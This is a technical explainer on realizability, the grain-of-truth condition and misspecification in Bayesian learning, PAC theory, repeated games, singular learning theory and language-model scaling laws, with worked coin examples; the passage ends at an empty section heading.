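# Realizability and the grain of truth in trained neural networks

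## What do "realizable" and "grain of truth" mean?

A learning problem is realizable if the process that generates the data is among the candidates that the learner considers. Statisticians call this a correctly specified model, learning theorists call it the realizable setting, and game theorists speak of beliefs that contain a grain of truth. Many theorems about learning depend on realizability, including theorems that a Bayesian learner's forecasts become as good as those of someone who knows the truth. Realizability depends on the world as well as the learner, so nobody can tell whether a problem is realizable by inspecting the learner alone.

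A learner's hypothesis class is the set of models or strategies that it can represent or gives weight to. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a bent coin: heads has probability 2/3, or heads has probability 1/3. The prior is the weight on each hypothesis before any data, here one half each. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to heads, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights, called the posterior, are 2/3 on the hypothesis that favours heads and 1/3 on the other. To forecast the next toss, the learner averages the two hypotheses' predictions using the posterior weights. This average, called the posterior predictive, gives heads a probability of 5/9.

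Log loss scores such forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Our learner gave the first head a probability of 1/2 and lost 1 bit. Someone who knew that the coin favours heads would have lost 0.585 bits. The expected gap between the two, averaged over how the coin might land, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the forecast from the truth:

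$$K(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where p is the true distribution and q the forecast. On the first toss it comes to 0.082 bits. A forecaster convinced of the wrong coin pays a third of a bit per toss in expectation, for as long as the tossing goes on. And one who gives probability zero to something that can happen has an infinite KL divergence, however rare the thing is.

Now let the coin's true probability of heads be 0.6. Neither hypothesis is right, so the class is misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that under regularity conditions the posterior then centres on the member with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, often called the pseudo-true model. Here that is the 2/3 coin, whose divergence from the truth is 0.014 bits per toss.

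### The realizable and agnostic settings

Statistical learning theory draws the line most sharply for classification. A learner sees labelled examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and must label new examples from the same distribution. In the realizable setting, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, define it, some member of the class generates the labels. In the agnostic setting the relation between examples and labels can be anything. ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of its target.)

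In *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), a realizable learner must bring its error rate below ε, while an agnostic learner must only come within ε of the error rate of the best classifier in its class. The agnostic guarantee doesn't limit that classifier's own error, so if it mislabels 20% of cases, a learner with ε = 1% may mislabel 21%.

The agnostic learner also needs more data. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The optimal number of examples is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. At ε = 1%, the agnostic learner needs 100 times as many examples, ignoring constant factors.

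The gap exists because one contradicting example is enough to rule out a candidate when the truth is in the class. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a number of examples proportional to 1/ε is enough to eliminate such candidates. When every candidate errs, the learner has to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 21% by counting mistakes. The noise in the measured error rate shrinks only as 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε².

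Still, for yes-or-no classification, the same classes are learnable in both settings, a standard textbook result that *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) restates. Without realizability, the learner needs more data and loses the guarantee of absolute accuracy.

Ben-David and colleagues study an intermediate case, where a fixed rule outside the class determines every label, so the class is misspecified but the labels have no noise. If any two members of the class disagree on at most K instances, the number of examples needed again scales as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that can grow as the cube root of K. Their learner memorizes the labels it has seen and uses the best-fitting member elsewhere. If no such K exists, the number of examples again scales as 1/ε². The effect of misspecification therefore depends on how much members of the class can disagree,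 as well as on whether the class contains the true rule.

### A prior that includes the truth

An agent rarely receives independent draws from a fixed distribution. The Bayesian version of realizability does without that assumption. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, takes a countable class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols. The hypotheses may have memory, trends or cycles. The learner predicts with the mixture ξ, the average of all hypotheses ν by their prior weights:

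$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

Realizability means that the true process μ is one of the ν, with a weight w greater than zero. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

$$\xi(x_{1:n})\ \ge\ w\,\mu(x_{1:n}),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\ \le\ \ln\frac1w .$$

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over steps, and the left side of the second inequality is the learner's total excess log loss relative to a predictor that uses μ. The inequality holds for every string of every length, so it also holds on average over strings drawn from μ. The learner's total expected excess log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w), however many symbols it predicts.

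With w = 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits, which averages a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. Each step's expected excess is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so at most 100 steps can have an expected excess of a tenth of a bit or more.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that whenever a learner guesses the most likely symbol and is wrong, it had given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2. If the truth has no randomness, each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture assigns to the true sequence, and that probability can never fall below w, the truth's initial weight. A learner that starts with w = 1/1024 makes at most 10 mistakes.

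Hutter extends the result to decisions. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the square root of the learner's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). With w = 1/1024, if the informed predictor's total expected loss is 10,000, the learner's is at most about 10,760.

These are strong results from a three-line proof, but they have two weaknesses. First, the bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. A false hypothesis that agrees with the truth for the first million symbols keeps its weight until then, and any loss it causes comes afterwards. Second, the bound can be very large when w is small. It grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so a weight of one in a billion gives a bound of only 30 bits. But under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit of its description, a truth that takes a million bits to describe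 has a bound of a million bits, which may be useless over any practical horizon.

### Weaker conditions, and what each one buys

A positive weight on the exact truth is a lot to ask. The table orders it with the weaker conditions, strongest first.

| Condition | Guarantee for a Bayesian predictor |
|---|---|
| Positive weight w on the truth | Total expected excess log loss of at most ln(1/w) |
| Absolute continuity | Forecasts of the whole future converge to the true ones, with no stated rate |
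| KL support | The average excess tends to zero, but the total can grow without limit |
| Approximate realizability, within error ε | The average excess ends up no higher than ε |
| No assumption | No accuracy guarantee, only comparisons with a stated comparator |

Absolute continuity requires that every event to which the learner assigns probability zero also has true probability zero, including events about infinite sequences. Leike gives an example where it holds although no fixed w works. The learner believes a coin is fair, but the coin actually lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair from then on. After t heads in a row, the ratio of the learner's probability to the true one is (3/4)ᵗ, which eventually falls below any positive constant w. Absolute continuity still holds because a tail eventually comes with probability 1, so an endless run of heads has true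 probability zero.

The clause about infinite sequences matters because a learner certain of the 1/3 coin still gives positive probability to every finite string of heads and tails. If the coin is really the 2/3 one, absolute continuity fails because heads will make up more than half of the tosses in the long run, which the learner considers impossible.

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity implies merging of opinions. This means that, with true probability one, the largest gap between the learner's probability and the true probability, over all events about the rest of the sequence, shrinks to zero. Leike gives the example of the statement that all ravens are black. If it is true, the learner's probability for it tends to one, even though the learner has seen only finitely many ravens at any time. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity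 is also essentially necessary for merging.

The theorem relates two forecasters and does not assume that either is correct. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes it as boosting agreement about what is possible to agreement about probabilities, and notes that under the usual Bayesian reading it concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. To show that a forecaster converges to the truth, we have to replace the other forecaster with the true distribution, and absolute continuity then becomes a claim about the world.

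Ordinary statistical models often fail this condition. Suppose a learner spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin whose true bias is 0.6. No single bias has positive weight, so the learner gives probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.6, an event whose true probability is one. No learner's beliefs can merge with every possible coin, a result that Leike credits to Ryabko. Yet this learner's forecast for the next toss approaches 0.6.

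KL support explains why. It requires positive prior weight on every set of models within a small KL divergence of the truth, with none needed on the truth itself. Martin and Hong (2012), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, work with independent draws and repeat the argument behind the ln(1/w) bound for a whole neighbourhood of models. If the models within ε of the truth have a combined weight W, the average expected excess over n observations is at most

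$$\varepsilon+\frac1n\ln\frac1W .$$

For the coin, the biases between roughly 0.54 and 0.66 lie within 0.01 bits of the truth and hold a little over a tenth of the prior. So ln(1/W) is about 3 bits, and the average excess over a thousand tosses is at most 0.013 bits. Longer runs allow smaller neighbourhoods, so the average tends to zero. The total excess grows without limit, but so slowly that in practice it is nearly as good as a constant. For a smooth family with d parameters, Hutter gives a growth of about (d/2) ln n, which for one coin is some 10 bits after a million tosses and 20 after a trillion.

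When the data are not independent, the average loss can vanish even though the learner keeps returning to its initial uncertainty. In an adaptation of another of Leike's examples, the true sequence is all ones, and the learner is certain of a one at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives a one a probability of 1/2. After a million steps it has lost 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per step, but at step 1,048,576 it will be as uncertain as it was at the start. For independent draws, *A note on Bayesian convergence rates under local prior support conditions* (2012) describes such recurring jumps as possible in principle but virtually impossible to build into a prior without knowing the truth. A learner can also forecast well without identifying the source. *New approaches to Bayesian consistency* discusses a known counterexample in which the prior has KL support but the posterior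 fails to concentrate near the true density.

KL support requires good models at every level of precision, but a class is approximately realizable if it contains a model within a single stated error of the truth, on a stated distribution of inputs. The proof barely changes, because the probability the mixture assigns to the data is still at least each member's probability times its weight, even if that member is false. If a member has weight w and its divergence from the truth is ε per step, the total excess loss over n steps is at most nε + ln(1/w). For the 0.6 coin, one member of the two-hypothesis learner from the beginning has weight 1/2 and a divergence of 0.014 bits per toss, so the learner loses at most 15 bits more than an informed forecaster over a thousand tosses. The bound holds for every member, so the member with the smallest sum gives the tightest limit. That may be a crude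 model with a large weight early on and a finer one with a tiny weight later.

The words "on a stated distribution" matter because a rule's error rate depends on how common each kind of input is. A rule that fails only on one kind of case, which makes up a thousandth of all inputs, has an error rate of 0.1%. If nearly all inputs were of that kind, the same rule would nearly always be wrong, even though neither the rule nor the right answers had changed.

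Without assumptions about the data, no learner can be guaranteed to predict accurately. For any learner that predicts bits, Leike describes a sequence in which each bit is one to which the learner gave a probability of at most 1/2. The learner does no better than a coin flip at any step, while someone who knows how the sequence is built makes no mistakes. The sequence need not be exotic, because if a program computes the learner's forecasts exactly, a slightly longer program prints the sequence. A learner can still have a bound on its regret, which is how much worse it does than a comparator such as the best model in its class. The agnostic guarantee was a bound of this kind.

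### Why game theorists say "grain of truth"

A player in a game is uncertain about the other players' strategies as well as the rules and chance events. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) treats the game and the other players' strategies as a single environment. Realizability then means that the player's beliefs about this environment, including the others' strategies, give positive weight to the true course of play. This condition is called a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer introduced the term and the condition in 1993 for players who learn to predict one another in repeated games.

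Wyeth and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the true environment has positive weight, from a weak form, in which absolute continuity is enough. Both forms also require that a player's best response to its beliefs, meaning a strategy that maximizes its payoff given what it believes the others will do, belong to the class of strategies the players consider. The coin example has no such requirement. The requirement is trivially met if the players consider only the strategies in a single Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own alone. In that case, every belief is correct from the start and the players learn nothing.

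A richer class is harder to find for players in a game than for a coin, whose bias does not depend on the learner's beliefs about it. Each player's strategy depends on what that player expects the others to do, and the others are forming expectations about that player too.

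## What is a trained network's hypothesis class, and can it contain the truth?

The two-coin learner has a hypothesis class because somebody wrote down two hypotheses, but nobody writes such a list for a neural network. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss on a set of examples, and it ends with one setting of the weights. At least four sets of functions could count as the network's hypothesis class, and the truth may belong to only some of them.

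The smallest candidate for the hypothesis class contains a single function, the mapping from inputs to forecasts that the network computes once training ends and its weights stop changing. This class contains the truth only if that function is exactly right. A language model forecasts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so its function would have to match the true probability of every token after every text that can occur.

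The largest candidate for a network's hypothesis class is the set of expressible functions, which are all the functions the architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The truth belongs to this set if some setting gets every forecast right, even if nobody could find that setting.

The reachable functions are in between. They are the ones that training is likely to find from a random start with a realistic amount of data. This set has no sharp boundary, because it depends on the training method, the data, the budget and what we count as likely.

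The last candidate hypothesis class is the set of in-context predictors. A language model's forecasts change as it processes more text, even when its parameters are fixed, and it can behave as if it were shifting weight among several predictors. This class contains the truth if one of those predictors matches the source of the text.

### What an architecture can express

The best-known theorems about which functions networks can express are the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved around 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε above zero, some network with a single hidden layer of finitely many units stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. With one input, two steep units can make a narrow bump, one switching on and the other cancelling it at a slightly higher input, and a row of bumps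 of different heights can approximate any continuous curve.

In this theorem, the number of units needed depends on the tolerance we choose. Some network will come as close as we like to the target, but if we fix the width in advance, even the best network can be far off. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, computes a line with at most 100 bends. It therefore crosses zero at most 101 times. If the target is a wave with 1,000 peaks and troughs of height 1, the network errs by at least 1 somewhere. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a close fit outside the region or that training will find the right weights.

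A prior spread over networks of every width can therefore have the truth in its KL support even if no network equals the truth. Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits*, claim a similar result for regression trees, which predict by splitting the inputs into ever smaller groups. They assume only that the true function is continuous on a bounded region, not that it is a tree. Their prior still gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, and the posterior converges to the truth at a rate of n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the distance takes about 16 times the data. Trees can keep splitting as data arrive, so they are comparable to a family of growing networks rather than to a network of fixed size, which cannot add units.

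The expressible class of a fixed-size network is finite, because computers store each weight with finite precision. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each allow at most 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion settings. If one setting were exactly right, a uniform prior over settings would give it a prior probability w of at least one in that number. The ln(1/w) bound would then limit a Bayesian learner's total excess loss to 1.12 trillion bits, which is still a very loose limit.

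What a network can compute also limits its hypothesis class. Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the precision of the arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, one pass through a transformer can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can. The gates in these circuits count their active inputs, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that these circuits cannot track a ball under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

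A source might produce texts that narrate such swaps and end with the ball's position. If the conjecture is right, no single fixed-depth transformer predicts the last word correctly at every length, although a large enough one can do so up to any given length. A model can get around this limitation by first writing out intermediate steps, since each token it writes gives it another pass, but not when it must predict the last word in one pass from a text that omits those steps.

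The true forecast can be infeasible to compute even when the text takes little computation to produce. For example, an author might pick two random 300-digit primes, print their product and then print the smaller prime. Multiplying the primes takes a computer an instant. Given the product, the true distribution puts all its probability on one number, but if factoring is as hard as cryptographers think, any feasible predictor loses hundreds of nats on that number (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Such passages are so rare that they hardly change the average loss, but they keep the exact distribution of human text out of the hypothesis class of any network that anyone could build.

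### What training is likely to reach

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is the most developed mathematical account of which solutions a learner tends to find. A model is singular if many settings of its weights compute the same function, as is the case for neural networks. For instance, if a unit's output has a weight of zero, the weights going into that unit don't affect the function.

The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning. It puts a prior on the weights and lets Bayes' rule act on n examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, review its central formula. For a region U of weight settings around a good solution u,

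$$-\log Z_n(U)\ \approx\ n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n .$$

Z is the region's weight after n examples, before rescaling, and ℓ is the average log loss of u on those examples. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity and is lower when the solution sits in a broad basin, where many nearby settings do almost equally well.

Suppose we subtract the loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution. In the realizable case, where u computes that distribution, the term proportional to n cancels and the total excess loss is about λ log n. In an ordinary smooth family, where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the (d/2) ln n growth that Hutter found. Redundant weights make λ smaller, so a network's excess loss can be much lower than its parameter count suggests. If the best available solution has an excess of ε per example, the total is about nε +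 λ log n, and the nε term eventually dominates.

Watanabe's theorems also need an extra condition in the unrealizable case. Roughly, if a solution is nearly as good as the best one on average, the difference in their performance must also vary little from example to example. Realizability implies this condition. The condition fails when two wrong solutions tie for best on average but make different forecasts, because the accumulated evidence for one over the other then follows a random walk.

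Even if the truth is in the class, the posterior may favour something else until there is a lot of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region around the truth has λ = 1,000, while a simpler solution has λ = 100 but a loss 0.001 nats per example higher. By the formula, the posterior favours the simpler solution until 0.001 n exceeds 900 ln n, at about 15 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this because the simpler solution might be an unsafe one that the training data penalize only slightly.

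In practice, though, networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. This method starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss downward. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the weights with high posterior probability, but they hypothesise that the weights it tends to find change over training much as the posterior changes with more data. They also remark that nobody believes an image classifier trained on CIFAR, a standard set of small pictures, learns the exact distribution behind the images.

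Vaintrob objects to the further step of applying the theorem to real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he grants that the formula is correct for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. But he argues that the number of examples needed can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights, and networks have many weights. The formula also depends on the loss being exactly singular in the limit, so a tiny mismatch between the idealized model and the real one can change the answer.

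A model with a single weight θ illustrates the mismatch. If the loss is θ⁴, λ is 1/4. Adding a correction of 0.0001 θ² changes λ to 1/2, the value for an ordinary parameter. But the correction only starts to matter at around 100 million examples. With fewer examples, the idealized value of 1/4 describes the learner better than the exact limit of 1/2. The approximate theory works over a wide range here because the large and small effects are cleanly separated.

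Vaintrob argues that networks often lack such a separation, and gives two examples. The first is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two thinner matrices. Singular learning theory would treat the matrix's small components as zero and its large ones as clearly nonzero. In practice the sizes of most components fall off gradually, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between small and large. He finds that the theory's prediction gets even the rate of growth wrong. The second example is a network that learns addition on a clock face. According to a different theory, confirmed by experiment, the leading term there comes from the number of units, whose weights are all drawn from a common distribution, and not from a basin around a singular point.

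Vaintrob concedes that worst-case arguments are weak on their own, and he only sketches the mathematics of the matrix example. He also thinks highly of the experiments done under the theory's name, though he thinks they measure something real without confirming the formula. If he is right, we can measure what kind of solutions training tends to find, but we can't yet use the formula to tell whether training would reach a true solution, if one exists.

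### Does ruling nothing out give a grain of truth?

A language model doesn't necessarily have a grain of truth just because it rules nothing out. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns a score z for each token into the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Apart from rounding, the result is never zero, so the network gives every token some probability.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, comes close to this reading. The paper proves that certain agents built on language models end up near a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. The proof assumes a grain of truth, which the paper correctly defines as absolute continuity. The paper then explains the assumption as a requirement on the model's support, namely that the model should not give zero probability to events that can occur. That is accurate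 if "events" includes events about infinite sequences, but a softmax guarantees nonzero probability only for events about finite ones.

A computable distribution can easily give every finite string positive probability, but a grain of truth requires more. Wyeth and colleagues need such a distribution for a small step in a proof, and they treat its existence as obvious.

Take a fair coin and a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.6. As with the learner certain of the 1/3 coin, every finite string gets a positive probability. The expected excess loss per toss is

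$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204\ \text{nats}.$$

The true probability of at least 550 heads in the first 1,000 tosses is below one in a thousand, but the forecaster gives this event more than 99.9%. Over an infinite sequence, the share of heads tends to 0.5 with true probability one, and the forecaster gives that event probability zero. The two laws are mutually singular, which means that some event has probability one under one law and zero under the other.

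Shizuo Kakutani found the exact dividing line in 1948. Let the observations be independent, with true distribution pₜ and forecast qₜ at step t, and let both give positive probability to the same outcomes. Then the two laws over infinite sequences are either absolutely continuous with respect to each other or mutually singular, with nothing in between. They are absolutely continuous exactly when

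$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_x\sqrt{p_t(x)\,q_t(x)}\ >\ 0 .$$

Each factor measures the overlap between forecast and truth at one step, and equals 1 only if they agree. For the coin, each factor is √0.3 + √0.2, or about 0.995. The product of a thousand such factors is about 0.006, and the infinite product is zero.

If the forecaster improves over time and gives heads a probability of 0.5 + δₜ on toss t, the criterion reduces to whether the sum of δₜ² is finite. An error of 0.1/t meets it, but an error of 0.1/√t does not, even though the forecasts converge to the truth. In the second case, the total excess log loss is only about 0.3 nats after a million tosses and would take more than 10²¹ tosses to reach one nat, so failing absolute continuity is not always a practical problem. A constant error is a practical problem, because the 0.6 forecaster's excess loss grows by about 20 nats per thousand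 tosses for as long as the coin is in use.

In the 1970s, Yuri Kabanov, Robert Liptser and Albert Shiryaev extended the criterion to dependent sequences, such as text. The squared errors of the step-by-step conditional forecasts must still have a finite sum, with probability one under the true distribution. A network whose errors don't shrink to zero fails this criterion, whatever the form of its last layer.

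Smoothing, which Kang mentions as useful in implementation, can do harm. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of heads and a forecaster knows this, but mixes 1% of a fair coin into every forecast. Each forecast is now 0.896. The error is small but permanent, so the forecaster's beliefs are now mutually singular with the truth. The forecaster could safely have put 1% of the prior weight on the hypothesis that the coin is always fair instead, because the correct hypothesis would have kept the other 99%.

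The 0.6 forecaster likewise needs another hypothesis, that the coin is fair. If it gives that hypothesis a prior weight of one in a million, its total excess is at most 13.8 nats. Without the hypothesis, its excess passes that amount in under 700 tosses. Elsewhere in the paper, Kang meets this need by assuming that an agent chooses from a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one. That assumption gives a real grain of truth, but it is a much stronger claim about the agent than that its probabilities are positive.

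Every deployment ends, so only strings of limited length occur in practice. A softmax network gives each of these positive probability, so the true distribution over them is absolutely continuous with respect to the network's beliefs. But the theorem on merging of opinions is about the long run, and it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions by any fixed time. Over a finite deployment, the total excess loss matters, so we need to know how large the network's error per token is.

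### What a scaling law implies for language models

Scaling laws offer an estimate. They are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many networks of different sizes. The most widely used gives the loss per token as

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2022, in the work that produced the model Chinchilla, and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with losses in nats.

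As the amount of data grows, the data term vanishes but the size term A/N^α remains. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083 nats per token. If E is the loss of a forecaster who knows the truth, a network of this size will have a loss at least 0.083 nats per token higher, however much text it trains on. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the data term adds another 0.16.

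An excess of 0.083 nats per token means that the network gives the actual token about 8% less probability than the truth does, on a geometric average. Over a document of 1,000 tokens this adds up to 83 nats, so the network gives a typical document about 10⁻³⁶ times its true probability. A prior weight of one in a billion on the truth would limit the total excess to 20.7 nats, which the network passes after about 250 tokens. Any fixed positive weight w sets a limit that the network passes if the text is long enough. For the weight of one in 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion, which came from counting every 16-bit setting, this takes roughly nine trillion tokens. Averaging over all networks of this size doesn't help in the long run if each of them has such an excess, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

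The size term describes trained networks, so it applies to the reachable functions. The same 70 billion weights may have better settings that training doesn't find, so 0.083 is only an upper estimate of the expressible class's shortfall. Even that holds only if E is the entropy of text, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

Many people read E that way. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) attributes the reading to the 2022 work. But E is the value of a fitted curve at infinite size and infinite data, and the curve's shape beyond the largest experiment is assumed. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists this shape among its assumptions and names several rival formulas. Even a perfectly estimated E would include any weakness that all the networks share, such as a limit on how much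 earlier text they can read, so it could lie above the entropy of text. The true excess would then be larger than the size term.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the 2022 data and obtained new estimates of E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the re-analysis found that the published 2022 values fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and that an optimizer that stopped too early had produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

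Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the formula itself. They trained 134 networks of up to 4.9 billion parameters and fitted both the standard law and a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

$$L=\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}+E .$$

With k = 1 this is the standard law. The best fit had k = 0.31, and it predicted three much larger held-out runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the standard law. The table applies each fit to a network of 70 billion parameters with unlimited data. For the last two rows, this is far beyond the networks in the experiment.

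| Fit | E (nats per token) | Size-dependent excess |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Videau and colleagues, standard law | 1.75 | 0.10 |
| Videau and colleagues, with power k | 1.14 | about 0.4 |

The first two rows and the last two use different text, so their values of E aren't directly comparable. The last two rows use the same data, and changing the formula between them lowers E by a third and quadruples the excess. On a second dataset, the same change lowered E from 0.45 to almost zero. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text is nearly free of randomness. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible.

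An example from physics supports the same conclusion. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the standard law to networks that sort particle jets into 210 classes. Some jets are inherently ambiguous, so even a perfect classifier has a positive loss, which is the true floor. The fitted floor was nevertheless near zero, with an upper limit of about 0.2, and the paper does not interpret it as the true floor.

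Even with the right formula, very different values for its parameters can fit the same data almost equally well. In one synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible score whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the scale of the data. On four real datasets, estimates from fits at least as good as the one the usual procedure returns differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because that procedure often stops short of the best fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the standard law's predictions get worse the further a run lies beyond the fitted range. But the best ratio of data to model parameters, which the law was designed to find and which does not depend on E, has held up fairly well under re-analysis.

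We can put a lower bound on a network's error without estimating E. No forecaster has a lower expected loss than one who knows the truth, so if a larger network has a lower expected loss than a smaller one on the same text, the smaller one's distance from the truth is at least the difference. In both the 2022 and the 2024 fits, the gap between a network of 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens and one of 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion is a little under 0.6 nats per token, and E cancels in the subtraction. The smaller network's frozen function is therefore wrong by at least that much on average, on this kind of text. The largest network at any given time has no better network to compare it with, so its error can only be estimated from a fitted E.

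## What goes wrong when the truth lies outside the class?

Suppose the learner that starts with equal weight on the 1/3 coin and the 2/3 coin watches a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. The exponent is a random walk with steps of +1 and −1. Its standard deviation after n tosses is √n, so after 10,000 tosses the odds typically favour one of the wrong hypotheses by near 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

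The favoured hypothesis also never stops changing, although the gaps between changes tend to get longer. In 10,000 tosses the walk returns to zero about 80 times on average, and after about half of those returns the other hypothesis becomes favoured.

Updating also makes this learner's forecasts worse. Before the first toss, its average of the two hypotheses gives heads the correct probability of 1/2. Once nearly all its weight is on either hypothesis, its expected excess loss is 0.085 bits per toss. Over 10,000 tosses, its expected total excess loss is about 810 bits, whereas a learner that ignored the data would have none.

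*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) analyses the same example with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. It connects the example to Yang's 2007 conjecture that a similar tie between wrong models explains why Bayesian methods are overconfident about evolutionary trees. If the coin isn't fair, one hypothesis is closer to the truth and eventually wins, but more slowly than a true hypothesis would. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.2 hypothesis has a 10% chance of being level or ahead after 50 tosses. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be about 0.0002%.

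### Where the posterior goes

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution and under regularity conditions, the posterior weight of any neighbourhood of the set of pseudo-true models tends to one. In a finite class, if a model's KL divergence from the truth exceeds the smallest by Δ nats, its odds against the best model shrink roughly like e^(−nΔ) after n observations. For the fair coin, both hypotheses are pseudo-true, so Berk's theorem holds trivially and doesn't determine how the weight is split between them.

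Even with a single pseudo-true model, the posterior can be much too narrow around it. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved this in 2012 for smooth models with finitely many parameters, where the pseudo-true parameter is unique and the posterior closes in on it at a rate of 1/√n. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution, and its covariance differs from that of the best-fitting parameter across repeated samples:

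$$\text{posterior: }\ \tfrac1n H^{-1}\qquad\qquad \text{repeated samples: }\ \tfrac1n H^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

H is the curvature of the expected log loss at the pseudo-true parameter, and J is the covariance of the gradient of the log loss for one observation. If the model is correct, H equals J and the two formulas agree. Otherwise, a 95% credible set, one to which the posterior gives 95% probability, can contain the pseudo-true parameter much less than 95% of the time.

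For instance, suppose we estimate an average and assume that the noise has variance 1 when its variance is really 4. The 95% credible interval is half as wide as it should be, and it contains the true average only about 67% of the time. More data makes the interval narrower but doesn't improve this percentage. As Jewson notes, more data gradually reduces the effect of a bad prior but generally doesn't correct a misspecified likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the data under each parameter value.

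None of this has to hurt average prediction, because the bound of nε + ln(1/w) on total excess log loss doesn't require a true model. For models with k parameters, the learner's expected total log loss typically exceeds that of the pseudo-true model by at most about (k/2) ln n. Misspecification is therefore harmless if the pseudo-true model is accurate enough, the future resembles the past, and we care only about log loss. Whether a transformer behaves like such a learner on an unfamiliar task is an empirical question.

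### Good log loss with bad predictions

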